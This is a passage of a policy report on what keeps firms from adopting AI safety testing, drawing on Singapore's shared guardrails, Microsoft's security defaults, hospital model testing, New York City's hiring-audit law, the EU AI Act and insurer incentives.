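An outside service could take over most of the logging, the test environment, the running of the gate and the rollback. Those tasks take 166 of the 344 hours in the first year but only 64 of the 226 hours in later years, so outside supply helps most with getting started. The remaining hours go to writing cases and reading conversations, which require someone who knows the retailer's customers and rules.

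### Sharing a service

Singapore's government shares AI safety tools among its agencies. Its technology agency, GovTech, runs a platform where agencies can build, test and launch AI applications, as Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. The platform offers approved commercial language models with a set of guardrails, called Sentinel, already built in. Agencies that use these models do not have to find, buy or connect guardrails themselves.

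Sentinel checks for problems such as abusive language, leaked personal details and prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a model processes. GovTech lets each user adjust the confidence level at which a filter acts, so a public chatbot can have stricter settings than an internal one. GovTech's *Litmus* describes a second service, which tests applications and can run as part of an agency's release process. Facebook's code checker finally got results at the same stage of the work.

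Sharing makes specialised safety tools more practical to build. GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* quotes Gabriel Chua, a GovTech data scientist, as saying that Western companies' filters fall short in Singapore because people mix languages and use Singlish, the local form of English. GovTech therefore built its own filter, LionGuard 2, which covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, according to GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* If such a filter took 5,000 hours to build, few agencies could justify building it alone, but sharing it across 100 applications would bring the work down to 50 hours per application.

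GovTech also arranges bulk contracts through which agencies can hire professional security testers. It recently began grading the testers by capability, so that the most critical systems get better testing and agencies don't just take the lowest quote. A small agency would struggle to judge testers' abilities on its own.

The potential scale is large. The government has more than 2,000 digital systems, and The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that more than half of the 150,000 officers regularly use the government's own chatbot. But GovTech still labels Litmus a "proof of concept", and its *Sentinel* page gives Sentinel the same label. The number of government AI applications that ran Litmus before their latest release would be much better evidence of success than the number that could have run it.

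GovTech offered Sentinel only to public officers and government applications during its closed trial, so private firms could not use it, though GovTech has made LionGuard 2 available to outsiders. Government agencies can also share more easily than competing firms can, because they have a common owner and no reason to hide faults from one another. The closest private equivalents are franchises and hospital chains. A franchise with one returns policy could write one set of refund test cases for all its shops.

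### Safeguards that are on by default

A model or platform supplier can go further and switch a safeguard on for everyone. The best figures come from computer security. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. Miller (2025) reports that fewer than 2% of monthly users adopted it when Microsoft first offered it to all its business customers. In October 2019, Microsoft began switching it on for new customers as part of a package called security defaults. A few years later, Microsoft reported that the package protected more than 30 million organisations and that most customers left it on.

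Microsoft also found that these organisations had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole. This was not a trial, and the protected organisations were mostly newer customers. When Microsoft extended the defaults to older customers, it left out those that had premium licences, had set their own access rules or still used old sign-in software. Organisations with old sign-in software may be easier to break into, which would make the defaults look more effective than they are.

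The comparison can also understate the effect, because "customers as a whole" includes the protected ones. If half of all customers had the defaults, the other half would have nine times as many compromises as the protected half, a gap of 89%. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 80%. The evidence that defaults raise use is stronger, even though one figure counts users and the other counts organisations.

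Cloud companies have begun to supply AI safeguards in a similar way. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure applied filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default to the OpenAI models it hosted, while Amazon's Bedrock offered similar filters that customers had to set up. Both services also had tools for running evaluations, but customers had to choose or write suitable test cases.

This division is likely to last. A stolen password works in much the same way at a bank and at a bakery, so one setting can protect both. Some AI faults are also similar across firms, including leaked card numbers and instructions for making weapons. But a supplier can't recognise a false promise about refunds without knowing the shop's policy.

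### Hospitals and their records supplier

Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 90% of American hospitals on the leading electronic records system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on other systems. Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, the leading supplier's customers also tested more, which might suggest that a good supplier leads its customers to test.

| Share doing this for all or most models, 2024 | Leading supplier's customers | Other hospitals |
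|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 80% | 52% |
| Tested for bias | 64% | 45% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 63% | 49% |

Multiplying the shares shows that about 72% of all the leading supplier's customers used predictive AI and tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 26% of other hospitals. The supplier may explain part of this difference, since ready-made models and good records make both use and testing easier. But hospitals with more money and staff may also be more likely to choose the leading supplier and to test more.

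The gap in use between chain and independent hospitals is even larger, at 86% against 37%. If chains favour the leading supplier, chain membership may explain part of the gap between that supplier's customers and other hospitals. Between 2023 and 2024, bias testing rose by 19 percentage points among the leading supplier's customers and by 3 among other hospitals, but it also rose much faster in chains than in independent hospitals. The published percentages don't separate the effect of the supplier from that of chain membership.

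Getting models from a records supplier does not go reliably with testing them either.

| Kind of hospital, 2024 | Uses models from its records supplier | Tests all or most models for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 25% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 89% | 72% |
| Government-owned | 86% | 53% |
| Independent | 82% | 41% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 90% | 59% |

For-profit hospitals used their records supplier's models least and tested most. Nearly all critical access hospitals had their supplier's models, yet they tested less than larger hospitals. These figures don't rule out a supplier effect, because they cover all records suppliers, not just the leading one, and some groups overlap. They do show that a hospital can get a model from its supplier without also getting the staff or habits needed to test it. Data from hospitals that changed supplier would be better evidence,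 especially if their testing rose soon after the switch while similar hospitals' testing stayed the same.

### The case for and against relying on the supplier

Generic settings miss local harms, as GovTech found with Singlish. A supplier has to choose filters that suit most of its customers, so it will tend to leave out harms that are rare overall, even if they are common at one firm. A gap in a default filter also exposes every firm that relies on it, whereas a gap in the retailer's test cases puts only one chatbot at risk.

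The company that sells the model may also sell the filter and the tool that scores both, and a poor score could reduce its sales. This conflict of interest can matter even when the company is honest, as Epic's figures for its sepsis model showed. Microsoft's 80% is also a supplier's figure for its own product.

A third worry is that firms with a default safeguard may never learn to test. They would then be less able to notice when the default fails or to judge whether another tool is better.

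Generic filters are still useful because many small firms, such as a bakery with a chatbot, would otherwise have no filter at all. Microsoft points out that many companies have no security experts, or even an IT team, and that these companies are often the most vulnerable. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft extended its defaults especially for companies without security staff.

Whether a default filter or firms' own testing prevents more harm depends partly on how many firms use each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a default filter stops 40% of a chatbot's harmful replies and 90% of firms leave it on, while a firm's own testing would prevent 85%. The default then prevents 36% of harmful replies across all firms. If only 2% of small firms would ever set up their own tests, those tests would prevent less than 2% of the total. Local testing would prevent more harmful replies than the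 default only if more than about 42% of firms did it.

A default could do harm among large firms if it led them to stop testing. If 60% of large firms would have run their own tests, those tests would have prevented 51% of harmful replies, more than the default does. Small firms do so little testing that the default could displace very little of it. Suppliers can therefore switch on safeguards for small customers with little downside, but a bank or hospital chain that cites its supplier's filter as a reason not to test deserves much more suspicion.

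Even a small firm can check what the filter blocks. The bakery's owner could collect 20 messages that the chatbot should never send, such as a promise that a cake is free of nuts, and see how many get past the filter. The filter might stop every insult but let through every false claim about nuts. The owner could then have the chatbot pass all allergy questions to a person, which requires no log or test suite.

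## What the firm gains from using the tool, and the rules that change it

Passing allergy questions to a person costs the bakery almost nothing, but most safety tools cost more. A firm may turn down a tool even if it understands the tool and has the staff and records to run it, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

### The firm's sum

Suppose a tool costs $120,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 6% to 3%. An incident would cost the firm $2 million in repairs and lost business, and would cost outsiders, such as customers whose details leak, another $5 million. These figures are invented.

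| | Firm | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the tool (6%) | $120,000 | $300,000 | $420,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the tool (3%) | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Saving | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Cost of the tool | $120,000 | – | $120,000 |
| Net result | −$60,000 | +$150,000 | +$90,000 |

The firm would spend $120,000 to save $60,000, so it declines, even though the firm and outsiders together would be $90,000 a year better off. Economists call the firm's own gain the private return and everyone's gain the social return.

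Training the staff would not change the decision. Even if it enabled them to remove the risk entirely with the tool, the firm would save $120,000, which is what the tool costs. More knowledge would help only if it cut the cost of running the tool by half.

Any one of the following would close the $60,000 gap.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| The law makes the firm compensate outsiders | At least $2 million of their $5 million loss |
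| A government pays part of the tool's cost | $60,000 a year |
| A regulator fines firms that do not test | A 10% yearly chance of a $600,000 fine |
| A customer insists on testing | A 10% chance of losing a contract worth $600,000 a year in profit |

Because these incidents are so rare, managers also have little chance to see whether the tool works. A subsidy, a fine or a contract gives them a reason to test even without that evidence.

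### Who loses inside the firm

A tool can be profitable for a firm and still lose money for the employees who would have to use it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) found this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. A traditional ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons (NBER, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology*, 2015), which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a way of cutting that wasted less of the sheet and gave it to a randomly chosen group of firms. Nearly all firms stood to gain from it, but after 15 months few had adopted it.

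The researchers suspected that the problem was how workers were paid. Firms typically paid cutters and printers per piece, and the new method slowed them down, at least at first. A cutter who worked 10% more slowly for a month would lose a tenth of that month's pay, while the owner kept everything saved on leather. Workers had reason to resist, and some misled the owners about how useful the method was.

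To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the technology. They offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings if the workers showed the owner that they could use the technology well. The payment was small for the firm but raised adoption significantly.

The demonstration may have mattered as well as the money, because it showed owners what their workers could do with the new method. In either case, the obstacle was between the owners and their workers. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the trial, adds that adoption was not related to the ability of managers and employees, the size of the firm or the quality of its output. This is evidence against absorptive capacity as the explanation in Sialkot, though a new way of cutting leather requires much less prior knowledge than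 an evaluation framework.

Engineers whose managers judge them on launch dates are in much the same position as the cutters. A safety test that delays a release by two weeks may save the company money, but it makes the engineers miss their target. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which people responsible for safety and fairness had to work within product teams' timelines and budgets, and could manage only superficial checks. Leaders often pushed back when safety and fairness work would delay a launch or cost money. Some practitioners said their colleagues had left for work with better resources. Start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies, since a firm that may run out of money next year has little reason to prevent an incident five years away.

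In several recent interview studies, companies had begun to judge staff partly on how well they documented continuing model evaluation, and this kept people doing a laborious task. Interviews can't show how much difference these targets made, and a company that rewards documentation may get more documents without better evaluation. The retailer could instead exclude days lost to a failed safety test when it judges whether engineers met a launch date. That would cost it nothing and remove the engineers' reason to dislike the test.

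The football trial also suggests that managers should be cautious about what staff tell them. An owner who asked the cutters about the new method might have concluded it was useless. An engineer who calls an evaluation tool too noisy may be right, as Google's engineers were about many of FindBugs's warnings, or may be protecting a deadline. An assessor can find out by running the tool on a few dozen cases without the engineer's help, and by asking what happened to the last person whose release was late.

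### The lawyer's objection

Legal departments may have their own reason to oppose testing, because a written record of a fault can become evidence against the firm. If a lender's test shows that its model refuses too many women and the lender does nothing for six months, a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for the test report first. The lender could have said it did not know about the problem if it had never run the test.

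The objection is weaker when the firm will fix whatever it finds, since a report looks much better in court if the firm promptly repaired the problem than if it did nothing. It is strongest when the firm must publish its results, or when a repair would cost so much that managers already know they won't make it.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep the review from opponents in a lawsuit. A cautious firm can then learn about its faults with less legal risk, but the findings are also kept from everyone else, including applicants whom the tool may have rejected unfairly.

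### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

Governments have previously changed what organisations gain from adopting a technology. In 2009 the United States began HITECH, a programme that paid acute care hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared these hospitals with others that were not eligible for the money. Yearly adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% among eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% among ineligible ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

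Adoption therefore rose by 11 percentage points a year in one group and about 3 in the other, so the programme's estimated effect is nearly 8 points a year. Adler-Milstein reports in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that the effect was especially large at for-profit hospitals. One would expect this if money was the obstacle.

The estimate assumes that, without the payments, adoption would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Acute care hospitals may have been about to adopt faster anyway, since they had already started and the ineligible hospitals had barely begun. Adoption grew faster proportionally among the ineligible hospitals, but a thirtyfold rise from almost nothing means little. Eight years of survey data help because they show how adoption was changing in each group before the payments began. A hidden difference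 between the groups would have to be large to account for a gap of this size.

The programme spent $27 billion on hospitals and other providers, according to AHA (2017), the hospitals' own association. Some of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted records without it. On the figures above, the programme caused about 55% of yearly adoption among eligible hospitals (7.8 points out of 14.2). If a $60,000 testing subsidy caused the same share of testing among eligible firms, the government would spend about $109,000 for each additional firm that tested. In the invented example, outsiders would gain $150,000 from each of those firms, so the subsidy would still be worth paying.

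A government that subsidised AI testing would find it harder to check whether firms used the results than to check whether hospitals use electronic records. The records programme paid hospitals for "meaningful use" of the software, not just for buying it. It is easy to see whether doctors type their notes or write them by hand, whereas a firm could claim a testing subsidy by producing a report it never uses.

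### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried a rule instead of a payment. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tools.

The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. Under an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. But the city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

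In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen job applicant might, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The study cannot show that employers are widely disobeying the law, though its result looks that way. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its procedures. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing.

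| Possible reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Some websites told applicants so |
| It does not know about the law | None in the study |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Lawyers described clients who took this view |
| It is still looking for an auditor | The trade was new in 2023 |
| It has an audit and will not publish it | Several auditors said they had such clients |
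| It sends the notice only to people who apply | The students did not apply, so they could not have seen one |
| It posted the documents where few would look | Letters to employers turned up two audits that the students had missed |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The figure doesn't show how many of them had no tool and how many had interpreted the law conveniently. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* described convenient interpretations. Several clients of one lawyer dropped their audits after the final rules narrowed the definition, arguing that people were sufficiently involved in the decisions.

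The published results suggest that employers also withheld bad news. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed two low ratios. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer when the researchers asked.

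An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to keep it private. The maximum fine for withholding it is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose the employer has a 2% chance of paying the full year's maximum, and publishing the audit would add a 5% chance of a $2 million lawsuit. On average, withholding would cost about $11,000 and publishing would cost $100,000. These probabilities are invented, but Wright and colleagues describe the same comparison and think some employers' lawyers may have made it.

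A safe harbour would change the comparison by barring plaintiffs from using a published audit against the employer. It might also protect an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 and did nothing about it. A sensible version would protect only employers that repaired the fault, or stopped using the tool, within a set time.

More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 by November 2024, in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. They came from only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, nearly all of which use software to manage applications. The rate of compliance must be higher than 2%, because the law doesn't cover all such software and not all those companies hire in New York.

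The audits are also weak evidence of fairness. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.75. This example is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a passing tool below 0.8. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that also found tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate, depending on the applicant's race and the role.

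### Why so little enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

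The department relied on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone whether its score outweighed other factors. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violation and lacked the resources to do more. But with two complaints and one problem found, it had little way of knowing how common violations were.

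The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. An employer reading that reply in early 2026 might reasonably have concluded that the risk of a fine had risen only slightly.

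The risk may be higher now because the department has a new commissioner, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official, along with more money, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. An assessor also needs that list to place a firm on the fourth step of the uptake scale. If many employers now draw one up, the threat of enforcement will have had an effect before the city collects a fine.

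The law may also have led employers to use less hiring software rather than test it more. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution. This helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer than the software was, and the law doesn't require audits of human decisions.

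### What the law requires of deployers now

The European Union has delayed the main duties in its AI Act. The Act's heaviest requirements cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which came into force on 27 July according to Cooley, moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some new bans were not delayed. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

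When the high-risk duties apply, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers will also have to assess the system's effect on people's rights. The Act doesn't plainly require a deployer to run a local evaluation, and the duty to monitor refers to the provider's instructions. A hospital or bank could probably comply while relying on the developer's accuracy figures, as hundreds of hospitals relied on Epic's. The retailer's refund chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk.

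Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed the duties so that companies would first have technical standards and guidance. A firm that knows exactly what a regulator will accept can write those requirements into its procedures, whereas a vague duty mostly leads it to hire consultants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also widen the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, which should help firms that wanted to test for bias but feared breaking privacy law.

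The United States has no general federal law on the subject, and New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the state laws passed so far as few and narrow. Hiring has attracted the most attention. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates and required them to tell workers when they use AI, but it does not require testing. California's regulators have also tightened their scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

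California's rules address the lawyer's objection. Under regulations adopted in 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently, what it found and how it responded. An employer that never tested loses a possible defence, and one that ignored a bad result is in an even worse position. The rules therefore reward acting on a result, the fifth step on the scale, which New York's law leaves to the employer.

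Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, criticises the Trump administration's campaign against disparate-impact law. Under that law, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if nobody meant to discriminate. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports fears that other federal policies will limit what states can do about discriminatory AI.

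If fear of federal enforcement kept New York's employers from publishing their audits, the federal retreat from enforcement should lead them to publish more. But applicants can still sue, so employers may be almost as afraid to publish as before. The retreat also weakens their reason to run an audit at all.

Banks have faced such expectations for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator told American banks to have their models, including those bought from vendors, checked by people independent of the builders, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The guidance set no fixed fines, but examiners visit banks regularly and can ask to see the results, whereas New York's employers had no regular inspections. Inspection may be one reason most AI-using firms in the Bank of England's survey had some way of explaining their models, though those firms also had the money, the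 statisticians and a commercial interest in knowing why a credit model refuses people.

### Insurers and customers

Insurers can pass on the incentive that liability law creates, but they can't supply one without it. This limits insurance as a private substitute for regulation, which people often propose on the theory that insurers will charge careless firms more. In the invented example, if an insurer covers the firm's own $2 million loss, the tool saves the insurer $60,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer can't afford a larger discount than that, so the firm still won't spend $120,000 on the tool. If the law also made the firm pay for the outsiders' $5 million loss, and the policy covered that too, the insurer could offer a discount of up to $210,000 and the firm would buy the tool.

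A firm gains very little from the tool if its insurance covers most of its losses and the premium does not depend on testing. Policy exclusions restore the incentive to use it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI. If a retailer's insurer adopts such a clause, the retailer must again pay for its chatbot's mistakes, unless it buys separate cover from an insurer that asks about its tests.

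No published study seems to have measured whether such clauses or discounts lead firms to test. Insurers also have little to base a discount on, because they have seen few claims and seldom know which customers tested properly. A premium that depends on ticking a box marked "we evaluate our AI" would have the same faults as a yes-or-no survey question.

There is slightly better evidence that customers' demands increase use. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which teams took work on explaining their models more seriously once customers had visibly asked for it. A buyer can give a supplier an immediate reason to use the tools by refusing to buy a product that fails the buyer's test. Buyers are also often the ones harmed when a product fails. A hospital that buys a sepsis model, for example, has a reason to ask for results on its own patients and has the records to check them.

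This works less well for people who are not customers. A job applicant does not choose the employer's software, and the employer may accept a tool that rejects good candidates as long as it finds enough others. Small buyers such as bakeries have a related problem, since they cannot dictate terms to a cloud company. A large buyer such as a government or a hospital chain can, and the supplier's smaller customers may then benefit from the tests the large buyer pays for.

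### Paperwork or budgets

Critics say mandates produce documents without changing practice. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and trace the idea to legal research on American personnel departments. After the civil rights laws, companies set up procedures that courts came to accept as proof of good faith, even where treatment at work had not changed. Their review suggests something similar may be happening with AI. In finance, health care and personnel management, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Ontario's surgical checklists may be another example, since reported use was near-perfect but deaths did not clearly fall.

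The same review also contains the best argument for mandates. In many of the studies it covers, practitioners got money and staff by telling their leaders that a law applied or soon would. Sometimes the prospect of regulation was enough. This worked best in companies that already had a legal and compliance department, where legal risks get more attention than ethical concerns.

The evidence for both findings comes largely from interviews. The findings are compatible, because practitioners can win a budget by citing a legal threat and the company can then spend it on documents. On the scale of uptake, the budget may get a firm as far as a dated result for every system, while the complaint about paperwork is about whether anyone acts on those results. Practitioners who won a budget are also likely to credit the argument they used, and few studies checked what the money achieved.

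If the expectation of regulation does help teams get budgets, some teams should have lost funding when Europe postponed its rules. Researchers could compare spending on high-risk systems, whose deadlines were delayed by 16 months, with spending on systems whose deadlines did not change. If spending fell only on the high-risk systems, that would be much stronger evidence than practitioners' recollections.

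A firm's choice between a real test and a worthless one depends heavily on whether the regulator can tell them apart. In the invented example, suppose a firm without an acceptable test faces an expected fine of $200,000 a year, and an auditor will sell a worthless report for $10,000. The table gives the firm's total yearly cost, including its expected losses from incidents.

| What the firm does | Inspectors reject 6% of worthless reports | Inspectors reject 50% |
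|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Buys the worthless report | $142,000 | $230,000 |
| Uses the tool | $180,000 | $180,000 |

With weak inspectors, the firm buys the worthless report and outsiders are no safer. It chooses the tool only if inspectors reject more than a quarter of worthless reports. The 6% rejection rate for weak inspectors is roughly New York City's record, if the state's auditors were right about all 17 problems where the city found one. At that rate, the tool would be the cheaper choice only if the expected fine exceeded about $830,000. The city's maximum is $547,500.

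A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that better auditing can change what firms do. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors they chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher, and Wright and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that audits can be false. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and sometimes had a second team check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

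New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The city could assign auditors at random without changing what the law requires of employers. It could also repeat a sample of the audits, but an AI audit is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement because the second auditor needs the same applicants' data and the same version of the software. The city would have to require employers to keep both.

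## Choosing an intervention and testing whether it worked

The Gujarat researchers suspected one obstacle and tested one remedy for it. An assessor inside a firm usually starts with half a dozen suspects.

Suppose a mid-sized insurer has a claims assistant that runs on a rented, closed model. It reads a customer's claim and policy and assesses whether the policy covers the loss. Claims handlers check its answers on large claims, but its answers on small home claims go straight to customers. The insurer releases a new version of the assistant every two weeks. Its engineers know of a free public evaluation suite for insurance chatbots but have never used it.

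### Six checks on one insurer

| Check | Finding that would end the inquiry there | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Handlers already correct every answer and record the corrections | Count the corrections each month |
| Tool | The suite's cases concern another kind of insurance | Adapt the tool: keep the software and replace the cases |
| Knowledge | Staff approve a worse version because its total score rose | Bring in advice |
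| Routines | Staff read results well, but running the test is nobody's job | Move the test into the release process |
| Complementary investments | The insurer has no claims it may lawfully test on | Share the cost of making some |
| Incentives | Testing would cost the insurer more than it saves | Change who pays |

The first check takes a morning. Nobody reads the answers on small claims, so the insurer has no substitute for testing them.

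The suite contains 400 cases. An experienced handler reads them in a day, keeps the 45 about home insurance and rewrites them around the insurer's own policies. The software works with rented models, so it needs no changes. If poor fit were the only obstacle, engineers would now start running the cases, and the assessor could check after a month whether they had.

Next, an engineer and the claims manager do a practical task like the one for the retailer's staff. Both approve a new version because its total score is higher, although it gets seven of the ten questions about storm damage wrong. They need a few days with a specialist, whom the firm could perhaps share with other deployers, as in the Colombian groups.

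The insurer's release process has no step for testing, and no one has time set aside for it, so the insurer also needs a release gate like the retailer's.

The insurer is in a better position on complementary investments because it already has 200 made-up claims, with photographs and invoices, that it uses to train new handlers. An insurer without them might have to spend $60,000 on a set. Ten insurers could share one for $6,000 each, though each would have to work out the right answers under its own policies.

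An insurer's incentive to test its assistant depends on which way the assistant errs. This insurer's assistant mostly promises cover that the policy doesn't give, and the insurer honours those promises, so it has good reason to test. But suppose another insurer's assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, worth $600 each, and one customer in ten complains and gets paid. That insurer keeps $540,000 a year that it owes, and would lose that money if testing ended the mistakes. A regulator could remove the gain by sampling refused claims and making the insurer pay every customer it had wrongly refused. Adding a fine would give the insurer a reason to test.

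### Two limits at once

At the first insurer, staff misread results, and nobody runs the test. Suppose five of its 26 releases a year make the assistant much worse at one kind of claim and slightly better elsewhere.

If the insurer only trains its staff, they know how to read a log but don't have one, and all five bad versions go live. If it only adds the test to the release process, staff set the test to pass any version whose total score has not fallen, and all five bad versions pass. If it does both, staff set a separate limit for each kind of claim, and the test might stop four of the five.

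An assessor who stopped at the first finding would have recommended training, which would have achieved nothing. *Unpicking the Productivity Puzzle* (Phipps and Fuller, 2024) reviews 32 British projects that encouraged small firms to adopt technology and better management. It warns that designers of business support often make the same mistake by assuming, without saying so, that the barrier they chose to address is the only one holding firms back.

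Before paying for a remedy, the assessor can take the inexpensive precaution of asking staff to walk through the next release as if the remedy were already in place. For example, the assessor might say, "You can now read the log. Who gives it to you, and on what day?" If nobody can answer, the insurer has a second limit that the remedy would not remove.

Incentives are a partial exception, because a firm that stands to lose money can buy its own training and change its own release process. Changing who pays may therefore relax several limits at once, but usually only a regulator or a large customer can do that.

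### How much a diagnosis is worth

Matching the remedy to the obstacle has helped only a little in health care, where researchers have tested it most. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (McHugh, Riordan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 79 trials of efforts to get health professionals to follow recommended practice. Strategies tailored to local obstacles did better than untailored ones, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If 20% of professionals followed a guideline after an untailored effort, about 27% would after a tailored one.

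Compared with no strategy, tailored strategies had an odds ratio of only 1.34. Both effects are probably small. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that an untailored strategy is worse than none, but they come from different sets of trials and their margins of error overlap.

An intervention may have no effect even after a thorough diagnosis of the obstacles. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention*, a study of obesity care in England, investigated the obstacles in detail, but its intervention produced no improvement. One difficulty was deciding which of the many obstacles mattered most. Experts also disagree about remedies. *A streamlined approach to classifying and tailoring implementation strategies* cites a study in which 169 researchers and practitioners gave widely differing advice on which of 73 strategies suited each of 39 obstacles.

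The choice of remedies may be partly to blame. Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice*, a summary of the same review, lists educational materials, training sessions and feedback as the most common remedies, and includes a lack of resources or incentives among the obstacles. Training nurses, for example, does not give them more time. The English study recommends trying remedies for time pressure and financial disincentives.

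This evidence supports a two-week diagnosis for the insurer, followed by a check on whether the remedy worked. It doesn't justify the year or more that health planners sometimes spend on diagnosis.

### A trial across many firms

One insurer's improvement can't show that advice works in general, since the insurer might have started testing anyway. A government body, funder or trade association could test whether advice works by giving it to a random selection of firms.

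No published trial seems to have done this for AI safety testing. The Center for Global Development counts 739 AI-related trials among 10,214 registered in two social science registries since 2019, but most are about behaviour, education and labour. The nearest studies tested individuals. In *RiskRAG* (2025), 50 AI developers compared two kinds of risk report while considering models for screening job applicants. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) showed proposed AI regulations to randomly chosen managers from a sample of more than a thousand in the United States. Those managers rated safety and privacy as more important and became less keen to adopt AI, but the study did not measure whether they went on to test anything.

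Trials with firms are feasible. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 start-ups in which researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others did.

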